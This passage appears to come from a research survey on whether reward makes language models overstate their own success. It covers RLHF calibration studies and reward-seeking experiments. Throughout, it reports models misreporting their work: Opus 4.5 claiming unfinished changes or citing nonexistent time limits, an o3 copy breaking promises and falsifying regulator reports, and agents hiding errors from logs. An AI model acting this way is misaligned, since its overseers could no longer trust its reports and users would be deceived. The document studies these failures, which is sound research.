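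Researchers also use payment to separate what people believe from what they say. Someone can overstate an estimate to impress the experimenter without believing it, and a proper scoring rule lowers their expected payment for doing so. But when the person also stands to gain or lose money from the outcome, the scoring payment gives them a reason to hedge, and the reported belief may understate their wishful thinking. Mayraz asked people about hedging afterwards, and Thaler paid in chances to win a fixed prize so that caution about risk would not distort the answers. An experiment that treats a language model's reward as the stake would need a similar safeguard, because the reward for stating a number can change the number without changing the belief.

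## What would it mean for a model's overconfidence to be motivated?

Mayraz never measured how much the students who played farmers hoped for a high wheat price. The experiment showed only that they predicted higher prices than the bakers did from the same charts. Researchers can put a language model to the same kind of test without settling whether it has feelings or desires. By this standard, a model's estimate of its own success is motivated if it rises when a high estimate would earn more, while the evidence about the task stays the same. Let $c(e,g)$ be the estimate a model gives on evidence $e$ when a high estimate would gain it $g$. The estimate is motivated if

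$$c(e,\,g_{\text{large}})>c(e,\,g_{\text{small}})$$

To count as motivated overconfidence, it must also exceed the model's actual rate of success.

The students knew what they stood to gain. A model's gains are harder to identify, because developers give reward during training and usually stop when they release the model. Past reward may have left a habit of giving high estimates regardless of the present situation. Or the model may have learned what graders reward and may adjust its estimates accordingly as it works. Either process could make estimates differ between two copies of a model trained with different reward slopes. If researchers instead took one finished model and changed only what it expected a high estimate to earn, estimates that came from habit would stay the same. The definition requires estimates to respond to that expectation, so a habit is not motivated in this sense,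 even though reward produced it.

### Four explanations of a high estimate

The reviewer that gave the failed OpenLibrary patch an 85% chance of success may have done so for any of four reasons. It may have had poor information because it overlooked the later step in the program. It may have had a trained habit of sounding sure, and would have given most plausible patches about 85%. It may have made a strategic report, internally representing the patch as doubtful but writing a high number because high numbers earn reward. Or it may have had a shifted belief, in which the prospect of reward raised the estimate that the model itself relies on.

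A bet would help to distinguish a strategic report from poor information or a shifted belief. Suppose the reviewer can accept a contract that pays $1 if the patch works and costs $3 if it fails, which is worth accepting only if the chance of success is above 75%. A model with poor information or a shifted belief would accept. A model making a strategic report would decline, provided it cared about the payment and nobody rewarded it for looking consistent.

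| Explanation | Estimate when a high number would earn more | Internal signs of confidence | Decisions with a real cost for error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor information | Unchanged | As mistaken as the estimate | Follow the mistaken estimate |
| Trained habit | Unchanged | More accurate than the estimate | Follow the internal signs |
| Strategic report | Rises | More accurate than the estimate | Follow the internal signs |
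| Shifted belief | Rises | Rise with the estimate | Follow the inflated estimate |

In a borderline case, training might permanently raise a model's belief in its own success, so that later changes in the stakes would not affect it. Reward would have caused the error, but tests on the finished model could not distinguish it from an error caused by poor information. Finding the cause would require comparing copies of the model that were trained differently. A similar problem arises for the theory that people deceive themselves in order to persuade others, since evolution could have favored an inflated self-image that people now have whether or not anyone is listening.

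The explanations can also combine. A model may misread its code and then habitually add ten points to the resulting estimate. Reading the code more carefully would then remove only part of the error.

### How reward can raise the numbers a model writes

The penalty in RLHF for straying from the starting model makes it possible to calculate where training would ideally end. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, set out the result. Let $\pi_0(x)$ be the probability that the starting model writes $x$, let $\pi(x)$ be the probability after training, and let $r(x)$ be the reward. Training tries to maximize

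$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi,\pi_0)$$

The second term is the penalty, and $\beta$ is its strength. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi(x)/\pi_0(x))$ over what the trained model writes. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Now define a new distribution

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

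where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting it into the objective and collecting terms gives

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi,\pi^*)$$

The first part does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is smallest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The best distribution is therefore the old one multiplied by $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ and rescaled. Without the penalty, the best policy would produce only whatever gets the highest reward, which Korbak and colleagues call distribution collapse. A model whose reward rose with every extra point of confidence would then write 100% every time.

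Suppose the starting model's reports on a certain kind of task follow a normal distribution with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10 points. Each extra point of stated confidence adds 0.01 to the reward, and $\beta$ is 0.05. A report of 80 earns 0.2 more than a report of 60, so training multiplies its relative probability by $e^{0.2/0.05}=e^{4}$, or about 55. Before training, the model wrote 80 about one-seventh as often as 60. Afterwards it writes 80 about seven times as often. Multiplying a normal distribution by an exponential in this way moves its mean and leaves its spread alone:

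$$\text{new mean}=60+\frac{10^2\times 0.01}{0.05}=80$$

The average report has risen by 20 points, although the tasks and the model's performance on them have not changed. Halving $\beta$ would double the shift and put the mean at 100, where the normal curve no longer makes sense because reports cannot exceed 100.

These figures describe an ideal end point. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the algorithms used for RLHF and RLVR only approximate this objective. The figures also assume a constant reward slope, and experiments would need to test whether real graders reward confidence this way.

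The formula has the same shape as Mayraz's model of wishful thinking, in which the mind multiplies an honest probability by $e^{\psi f(s)}$. Here $1/\beta$ takes the place of $\psi$. Korbak and colleagues interpret the calculation as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward where evidence would normally go, which is close to a definition of wishful thinking. But Mayraz's formula applies to how likely a person thinks each outcome is, while the training formula applies to how often a model writes each answer. A model could reach an average report of 80 because its internal estimate rose by 20 points, or because it kept the old estimate and learned to add 20 points when writing it down. Both earn the same reward, so the derivation doesn't show which would happen.

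There is some reason to expect training to inflate the written number more easily than the agent's internal estimate. An agent that overestimates its work internally will stop checking too soon and lose reward on tasks where an automatic test catches the mistake. Inflating only the written number doesn't have this effect. The argument is weaker where no test catches mistakes, since a false belief then doesn't reduce the reward.

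In people, one sign of motivated belief is that the bias grows as the evidence becomes more ambiguous. The formula also makes this sign harder to interpret in a model, because the shift in reports is proportional to the square of their standard deviation. If the starting model's reports had a standard deviation of 2 points instead of 10, the same reward would raise their mean by 0.8 points instead of 20. Reports may well vary more when a task is unclear, and inflation would then grow with ambiguity even if the model's belief never changed.

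### Whether the belief moves as well

*The Polite Liar* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that RLHF rewards models for seeming reliable and so makes them indifferent to the truth. This overstates the case, since people who rank answers can often recognize a wrong one. But the argument usefully predicts that training should change what a model asserts more than what it represents as true.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated shop where an AI assistant helped customers choose between three products. The customer wanted a particular feature, and the researchers controlled what the assistant knew about whether the cheapest product had it. They compared Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, before and after RLHF that rewarded user satisfaction. When the assistant had no information about the feature, the share of answers claiming the product had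 it rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. When the assistant had information that the feature was missing, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

To estimate what the model believed, the researchers asked it the same question in multiple-choice form and recorded the probability it gave each option. The model was much less confused about the products than its sales claims suggested. After RLHF it asserted claims much more often, especially those it gave a low probability. This is evidence that training changed what the model reported rather than what it believed, though the effects of training may simply not have carried over to the multiple-choice format. The claims were also about products, not the model's own work. And because nobody varied the reward for positive claims after training, the experiment can't show whether the model made them out of habit or as a strategy.

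A model's decisions are also evidence of what it believes, but models do not always act on the confidence they state. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) prompted models with a penalty for wrong answers and let them abstain. Neither their stated confidence nor their choice to answer changed significantly as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100. If a correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns nothing, answering makes sense above 9% confidence at the lowest penalty and only above 99% at the highest, so a model that was 85% sure should have switched from answering to abstaining.

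This is compatible with the finding of Kumaran and colleagues that confidence drives abstention. A model may decline the questions it is least sure of, yet not decline more questions when the penalty for mistakes rises. That is a problem for the test of motivation, because an experimenter who saw such a model accept a bet with a large penalty could not conclude that it believed its estimate.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* describes a 2026 study in which models answered a question, rated their confidence, and then saw their answer again and chose whether to give it to an imaginary user or abstain. Their ratings were more closely related to this choice than to whether the answer was right. Stated confidence may therefore partly express a readiness to assert something. Training that increased this readiness would raise both a model's stated confidence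 and how often it chose to give its answer, so a test based on decisions could make it look as if the model's beliefs had changed when they had not.

### Apparent-success-seeking and the reflex objection

Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, 2026) describes in detail how such tendencies look in practice. It draws mainly on experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Anthropic models that have since been superseded, on long or difficult tasks whose results are hard to check. In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to rebuild a program so that a user could interrupt it at various points. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program running on the old ones, added no interruptions and tested nothing. The existing tests still passed because they ran the old code. In its summary, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept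 the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the change, it said it had not.

Greenblatt almost never saw these models volunteer doubt about the quality of their own work. They reported success, or blamed failure on something outside their control. Greenblatt calls this pattern apparent-success-seeking, a tendency to appear to have performed well, possibly to the detriment of other aims. Greenblatt suspects it comes from a jumble of "subconscious" drives and rules of thumb that did well in training, together with motivated reasoning and confabulation, which means inventing explanations without realizing they are invented. On this account, the models have no single, coherent goal of looking successful and are not sabotaging anything on purpose. Greenblatt thinks the main cause is probably reward from graders that cannot properly check difficult work.

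The model quickly admitted the truth about the program when asked, which suggests that it had the information. This also counts against a belief so distorted that the model could no longer find the truth. But the question may have led the model to check for the first time, or may have worked as a hint. Greenblatt noticed that a model asked to look for issues sometimes assumed there must be one. An honest answer to a pointed question is therefore weak evidence of what the model represented when it wrote the cheerful summary.

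Critics of this account reply that even "apparent-success-seeking" suggests too much pursuit of a goal. They argue that a model pursuing reward would change its behavior when the evidence pointed to a better way to get it, whereas a reflex repeats whatever the situation. When a user objects to overselling, the model agrees, explains accurately why the habit is unhelpful, and then does it again. A model pursuing that user's approval would have stopped. The critics compare the behavior to the stock phrases that many models overuse, which probably once pleased an automated judge and now appear whether or not the reader likes them.

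Some of the behavior Greenblatt describes is hard to explain as a fixed habit. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a checklist to stop it from finishing early, but it skipped steps. When a second copy reviewed the work and found parts missing, the first copy cited time limits that did not exist. When the software required it to state that the checklist was complete before finishing, it sometimes did so falsely. A single habit would not get around three different obstacles, but a collection of habits with different triggers might. These anecdotes can't show whether the model was motivated or had many such habits, because Greenblatt did not vary what it could expect to gain.

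The dispute matters for self-assessment because the two accounts make different predictions. Telling a model that graders now reward modest estimates should lower its estimates if it is overconfident because it is pursuing reward, but not if its overconfidence is a reflex.

### Reasoning toward a rewarded conclusion

Both estimates and reasoning can be motivated. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) use a definition from psychology, in which motivated reasoning emphasizes the points for a desired conclusion and downplays those against it. They distinguish this from unfaithful reasoning, in which the written steps don't reflect how the model reached its answer. A model's written steps could faithfully reflect reasoning that was biased toward a conclusion from the start. That would be closer to a shifted belief, while a written argument that hides the real process would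 be closer to a strategic report.

Howe and Carroll trained Llama 3 8B Instruct in five settings. In one, they used 300 harmful requests and rewarded the model for complying. The other four used two sets of practical choices. In one set, the user had to choose between a safe option and a gamble, and in the other, between a smaller benefit now and a larger one later. For each set, they rewarded the model for recommending one option in one run and the other option in a second run. Each training set held about 230 examples, and they kept about 60 more for testing.

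The model wrote out its reasoning before each answer. It produced 16 responses to each prompt, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. They then trained the model to favor the higher-scoring response, and repeated the process ten times. On the practical choices, a program gave a response one point if it recommended the rewarded option and none otherwise. The reward did not depend on whether the reasoning was sound.

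At test time, Howe and Carroll added principles that opposed the training to the prompt. A model trained to prefer immediate benefits, for example, was told to favor long-term value. As training went on, models in all five settings followed the principles less, and their reasoning increasingly distorted the principles to fit the answer. One model justified choosing the immediate benefit by misreading a principle about helpfulness and dismissing the later reward because "I may not even need it in a year". Another argued that writing a racist essay would do good by making people angry and so raising awareness of racism.

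A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated how motivated the reasoning was on a scale from 1 to 5, and its average rating rose steadily over training. One researcher rated 50 examples by hand and was within one point of Gemini's rating on 46 of them, including 27 exact matches. The ratings may still partly reflect disobedience, since Gemini was shown the principles and might have rated any argument for the forbidden option as motivated.

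The experiment resembles the one with farmers and bakers. Models faced the same choices between safety and risk, and those with opposite rewards argued for opposite conclusions, so a general lack of ability or information cannot explain the difference. Rewarding only the conclusions was enough to change the reasoning that led to them. Rewarding an agent for reporting that a task is complete could similarly teach it to argue that an unfinished task is complete.

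The setup encouraged rationalization, however. On the practical choices, the prompt asked the model which answer it thought correct before taking it through the principles, so it had to reconcile them with its earlier answer. When Howe and Carroll simply told models to follow the principles, the models obeyed more often, but in most settings obedience still fell over training and motivated reasoning usually rose. They ran each experiment once, on one small model, and every training example rewarded the behavior that the later principles forbade. They also varied only past reward. The trained models had nothing to gain from either answer, so the results are equally consistent with a trained attachment to a conclusion and an active pursuit of reward.

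### Siding with the grader

To find out whether a model responds to present incentives, researchers have to change what it thinks a grader wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader prefers. They implanted such beliefs by further training on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that treat the grader's preference as an established fact. Stating the preference in a prompt would be a poor test, because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognize the test.

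The test has these steps:

1. One copy of the model trains on documents in which OpenAI's automatic grader rewards double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones.
2. Another copy trains on documents with the preferences reversed.
3. Both copies write code for the same tasks.
4. The researchers compare how often each copy uses double quotation marks. A higher rate in the first copy means that the grader's wishes outweigh the users'.

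The documents have to describe a conflict between the two parties, because if they mentioned only the grader, a model that wanted to help users might infer that users liked double quotation marks too. The documents also never describe how AI models behave, so the copies have no behavior to imitate.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. In most tests, the method correctly identified whom the version had been trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The original model already favored graders, and the training to please users had been less effective.

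They then examined four copies of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a capability-focused training run with no safety training. They tested each copy on every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law, using three matters of coding style. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence grew as training went on, while the relative influence of the other parties changed comparatively little. If the later copies had simply absorbed the documents better, they should have responded more strongly to every party.

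Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular file-editing tool, and then could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that demands honesty, while the other described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that demands finishing the task.

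| Saved copy of o3 | Broken promises when the grader rewards completion | Broken promises when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late copy already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, so the belief that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behavior most. In a second task, where the model could succeed only by falsifying reports to a regulator, the gap was again small for the early copy and large for the late copy.

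These results are the clearest evidence here that reward can affect what a model tells people as well as how it works. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the late copy recalled that leadership would object, called its plan "explicit deception" and went ahead. This report was strategic because the model represented its promise as false when making it. Nothing in the transcript suggests that the prospect of reward had changed the model's view of the facts.

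The same method identified models known to cheat. Redwood Research had trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and the Chinese open model Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks where they learned to alter the tests instead of solving the problems. On one matter of style, the average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* adds evidence against a simple reflex to use any conspicuous hint, because the hint's label made a difference. A copy of a model from late in OpenAI's training exploited a hint about how its answer would be scored when the hint was labeled with a word such as "reward", "score" or "grade", but not when the label was "cost" or "loss".

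Højmark and colleagues studied a single training run, mostly with short programming tasks, and had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably. They measured code style, promises and false reports, not estimates of success. They also stress that reward-seeking depends on the setting, since a model may reason about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training but hardly at all in ordinary conversation. The critics' reflexes could therefore still explain some overconfidence. The same model could inflate its estimates strategically when a task looks like a graded exercise and out of habit when a customer asks how the work went, so a test in only one setting could give the wrong explanation for the other.

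## Does rewarding a good impression raise a model's stated confidence?

The earlier calculation, in which training moved a model's average report from 60 to 80, assumed that each extra point of stated confidence earned slightly more reward. For training to have this effect in practice, graders would need to favor confident answers, training would need to pass that preference on to the model, and the model's stated confidence would need to have room to rise. There is evidence on all three conditions, but it is better for the first two.

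### How reward models score a confident answer

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models of the kind used in RLHF on RewardBench. This is a set of about 3,000 questions, each with a better answer, called "chosen", and a worse one, called "rejected". They told each model that answers would end with a confidence score from 0 to 10. Then they gave it the same answer twice, once with a random high score (7 to 10) and once with a random low one (0 to 3), and recorded which version received the higher reward.

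A preference for high scores on the chosen answers would be reasonable, since a good answer deserves confidence. The rejected answers are the better test. Leng and colleagues also attached low scores to the chosen answers and high scores to the rejected ones, to see whether the number could outweigh the quality of the answer. Their counts give these percentages:

| Reward model | High score preferred, chosen answers | High score preferred, rejected answers | Better answer preferred, no scores | Better answer preferred, misleading scores |
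|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM (Llama 3 8B) | 97% | 87% | 92% | 41% |
| Tulu 2 7B | 60% | 59% | 75% | 64% |
| Llama 3 8B reward model | 97% | 94% | 83% | 48% |

The reward model ArmoRM chose the better answer nine times in ten, but less than half the time when the answers carried misleading confidence scores. Tulu 2, a language model trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), was much less biased. DPO trains a model on people's rankings without a separate reward model, but researchers can use the trained model as a reward model. Reward models therefore differ widely in how much they favor confidence.

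The experiment shows that reward rises with stated confidence but not by how much, because Leng and colleagues counted preferences and did not report how much reward a high score added. It also doesn't show that people share the preference. The data used to train reward models seldom contain explicit confidence scores, so these models probably generalized from other features of the answers, such as an assured tone. There is some evidence that people respond to tone. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite work by Tom Hosking and colleagues (2023) in which people approved flawed answers that sounded assertive.

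### What training did to the numbers

Leng and colleagues then trained two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for RLHF. In the plain version, none of the 20,480 training prompts asked for a confidence score. In a second version, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for one, so that the score could affect the reward. They tested the models on six sets of questions, with and without written reasoning, for a total of 24 comparisons.

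The paper says that plain PPO made calibration worse, but its results are more mixed. Calibration error (ECE) rose in only 11 of the 24 comparisons, and in 15 when training included requests for confidence. ECE is also a poor guide to whether stated confidence rose, because training changed how often the models were right. On grade-school mathematics with written reasoning, Llama's accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and its ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. Its ECE may have fallen because it was right more often, without any drop in its stated confidence.

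Average confidence can be estimated from the published figures. If a model is overconfident in every bin, ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding accuracy back gives the average confidence. If it is underconfident in some bins, the sum is somewhat too high. In the mathematics example, the estimate rises from 98.5% to 99.6%. By this estimate, plain PPO raised average confidence in all 24 comparisons. These are the averages for each model:

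| Training | Llama: ECE | Llama: estimated confidence | Mistral: ECE | Mistral: estimated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 0.39 | 94% | 0.37 | 95% |
| Plain PPO | 0.35 | 95% | 0.37 | 96% |
| PPO with requests for confidence | 0.40 | 99% | 0.37 | 97% |
| PPO with corrected reward model | 0.32 | 92% | 0.30 | 90% |
| PPO with corrected reward calculation | 0.27 | 87% | 0.32 | 92% |

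RLHF raised stated confidence consistently but only slightly, because both models were already about 95% confident before it began. When the confidence score itself could earn reward, Llama's stated confidence rose almost to the top of the scale. On an object-counting test, its estimated confidence was 100% and its AUROC was 0.5, consistent with it giving 10 out of 10 every time. It was right on half of those questions when answering directly and two-thirds when reasoning first.

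Leng and colleagues tried the remedies shown in the last two rows of the table. For the first, they trained the reward model further on answers with random confidence scores, teaching it to prefer high scores on chosen answers and low scores on rejected ones. Afterwards, it preferred the high score for 64% of chosen answers and 38% of rejected ones, and it chose between answers without scores about as well as before.

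For the second remedy, they left the reward model alone and removed the confidence score before it graded the answer. They then adjusted the reward:

$$r=\hat r+w(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward for the answer without its score, $\bar r$ is a running average of such rewards, $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and $w$ is 2. If an answer scores one point above average, stating 90% adds 0.8 to the reward and stating 10% subtracts 0.8. For an answer one point below average, the signs reverse. The reward slope is thus positive for above-average answers and negative for below-average ones. The adjustment is linear in $s$, so when an answer's expected score is above average, stating 100% gives the highest expected reward, even if the answer is only slightly more likely than not to beat the average.

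The first remedy gave a lower ECE than plain PPO in 23 of the 24 comparisons, and the second in all 24. The most informative comparison is between the versions in the third and fourth rows of the table, which used the same algorithm and included some prompts asking for confidence, but had different reward models. Estimated confidence was about seven points lower with the corrected reward model than with the original. This is good evidence that the reward slope affects the confidence a model states.

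Neither remedy did much to help the models' stated confidence distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The corrected reward model produced a higher AUROC than plain PPO in only 13 of the 24 comparisons, and the corrected calculation did so in 16. Even the less confident Llama remained badly overconfident on some tasks. When it had to answer the mathematics questions without written reasoning, it got 10% right, but its stated confidence was still about 90%.

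### Whether newer models show the same pattern

Later studies mostly agree that models' confidence becomes less accurate after post-training (everything developers do to a model after it has learned to predict text). In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families before and after post-training. They asked the models for a percentage confidence in each of the four options to a multiple-choice question. ECE was higher after post-training in all six models, by between 0.16 and 0.27, and then ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. Underconfidence can add at most 0.25 to the ECE, because only one option in four is right, so much of this error must be overconfidence.

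This comparison covers all of post-training, which includes imitation of written examples as well as reward. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) separates the stages using saved copies of one model. The model answered about 0.3% of questions wrongly with high token probability before post-training, 2.8% after DPO and 3.8% after RLVR. These figures do not cover stated confidence. More directly, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites Xie and colleagues (2026), who found that models trained to imitate examples tend toward calibrated confidence, while several reward-based methods make models overconfident.

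Reward may still be adding to a tendency to state high confidence that began for other reasons. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examined three models before any training on a calibration reward. Fewer than 5% of their responses stated a confidence below 50%, and the stated values clustered at a few high numbers even when the answers were wrong. When a model rarely states low confidence, training has few low-confidence responses to reward.

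*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced much of the excess confidence in post-trained models to a small group of internal components that write the confidence number and are largely insensitive to whether the answer is correct. Altering only the ten most important components greatly improved calibration. This fits a trained habit better than a shifted belief, because the error arises mostly in the reporting. The study did not follow those components through training, so it can't show whether reward created them.

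Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also showed each model the same answer in two ways, as the user's and as the model's own earlier reply. Stated confidence averaged 18 points higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own. In a separate test, the gap was 11 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Simple sycophancy would have produced the opposite pattern, with higher confidence in the user's answers.

This resembles the self-serving bias that psychologists look for in people, but it could be explained without motivation. A model usually gives the answer it considers most likely, so learning that it gave a particular answer is some evidence that the answer is right. That evidence was misleading here because the researchers attributed every option to the model in turn, including ones it would not have chosen. When the answers appeared to be the model's own, confidence in the four options for a single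 question added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers asked. The experiment does not show motivation, because nothing in it changed what the model could gain from a high estimate.

### Answers that convince without being correct

A model can also make a good impression through the answer itself. Wen and colleagues trained a version of Llama 2 7B to answer questions about long stories by choosing one of two options and arguing for it, and a second model to write programs. They paid people to judge the work each model produced before and after RLHF, allowing three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

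People approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the work after training, although its accuracy barely changed. They also became worse at spotting mistakes:

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 41% | 65% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 47% | 70% |
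| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 30% | 48% |

The trained models made up more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the human judges wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models' remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

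Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the software for the story task cut off each story early. In about 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. They also found that the reward model never saw the story. The model being trained usually could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not have identified it, so learning to sound plausible was almost the only way to get more reward.

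Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new model but cut the story again, accuracy stayed near chance. They report that reward hacking had disappeared even then, but they define it as reward rising while accuracy falls. That definition excludes what Wen and colleagues described, which is a model becoming more persuasive with no change in accuracy. Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three experiments and did not use human judges.

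A longer version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team. They say many developers cut off long texts, and that they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because people with limited time can't check a long document either. The second point is somewhat persuasive, but it doesn't explain why the model being trained should also lack the story.

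The figures in the table are therefore a poor estimate of what ordinary RLHF does. They are better evidence about an extreme case, in which the model can't find the right answer and the grader can't check it. The experiment also measured only the human judges' confidence, not the model's, so it supports the idea that training can reward a good impression but doesn't show that the model's self-assessment changes.

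### Graders who see only part of the work

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what happens when graders see only part of what an agent did. In their model, the agent goes through a sequence of events $s$ with true value $G(s)$. The grader sees only an observation $o(s)$, such as a log file, and considers each sequence $s'$ that might lie behind it with probability $B(s'\mid o(s))$. The value the grader assigns is the average

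$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B(s'\mid o(s))\,G(s')$$

RLHF then trains the agent to maximize this apparent value instead of the true one.

Their main example is an agent that installs software. The installation may fail, and the agent can add an instruction that keeps error messages out of the log. If the log doesn't mention the program, a person reading it can't tell whether the agent never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error. Suppose a successful installation is worth 5, no attempt is worth 0, a visible failure is worth −2, and a hidden failure is worth −3 because it is harder to repair. Half of all attempts succeed, and when the log doesn't mention the program, the person thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure.

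| Agent's policy | True average value | Value as it appears to the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Try, and leave errors visible | ½ × 5 + ½ × (−2) = 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Try, and hide errors | ½ × 5 + ½ × (−3) = 1.0 | ½ × 5 + ½ × (−0.3) = 2.35 |

Hiding errors is worse for the person but looks better, so training rewards it. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A policy shows it if the grader overestimates its work by more than the best policy's and also rates it higher. The definition doesn't require an intent to deceive.

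With these values, hiding errors increases the agent's reward only while the grader puts the chance of a concealed failure below two-thirds, so a more suspicious grader would change the result. Suspicion can cause a different problem, which the paper calls overjustification. In a second example, the log shows nothing when an installation succeeds, and a distrustful grader assumes that the agent did nothing. The agent learns to print long reports that the grader would rather not read, which keeps the grader from underrating its work but makes the work somewhat less valuable. Lang and colleagues prove a result for cases where events fully determine what the grader observes. If training settles on a policy that is not truly the best, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with any truly best policy that training would not choose.

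The theory therefore does not predict that agents will always exaggerate. If graders knew exactly how the agent behaved and reasoned perfectly about what they couldn't see, apparent and true value would be the same, and exaggerating would not increase the reward. Lang and colleagues also leave out the case closest to self-assessment, in which the agent tells the grader how the work went. Their argument extends naturally to this case, because a grader who cannot check the work may rely on the agent's account. But the reward for a high self-assessment would still depend on how much the grader believed it.

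Recent agents behave as one would expect if their graders had been too trusting. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review collections of files and checked which files the agents had opened. When agents missed some files, about 80% of their final reports claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. The researchers did not examine how the agents were trained, so the results cannot confirm the cause.

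### Evidence against a uniform upward push

If post-training always rewarded favorable estimates, its effect should have the same direction in every family of models. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, found that it does not. They wrote 60 short scenarios about other people's prospects, such as a student preparing for an exam or a shop considering online sales. They asked each model for the probability of the good outcome and, separately, for the probability that it would not happen. The two answers should add up to 100%. They define a measure called Skew as

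$$\text{Skew}=s^+-(100-s^-)$$

where $s^+$ is the percentage given to the good outcome and $s^-$ the percentage given to the bad one. In one example, GPT-5.4 gave a student a 72% chance of passing an exam and, when asked the opposite question, a 20% chance of not passing. The Skew is 72 − 80 = −8, which Cho and Koshiyama read as pessimism. A positive Skew counts as optimism.

They compared eleven models before and after post-training:

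| Model | Skew before | Skew after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
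| Gemma 2 2B | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Skew rose in all four Llama models and fell in all five Qwen models. Some starting values are unreliable because only about 60% of answers from the two untrained Llama 3.1 models, and 11% of those from Mistral, were in a usable format. Models in the same family also share much of their training, so the five Qwen results are not independent. Even so, the contrast between the two families is too consistent to dismiss.

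The meaning of the contrast is less clear, because Skew does not measure optimism. Its definition simplifies to $s^++s^--100$, the amount by which the two answers exceed 100%, so it treats good and bad outcomes the same way. A model has a Skew of +20 whether it gives success 70% and failure 50% or success 50% and failure 70%. A very optimistic model that gives success 90% and failure 10% has a Skew of zero. In the paper's breakdown, GPT-5.4-mini has one of the highest scores for optimism, +13.1, because it gave good outcomes an average of 57% and bad outcomes an average of 56%.

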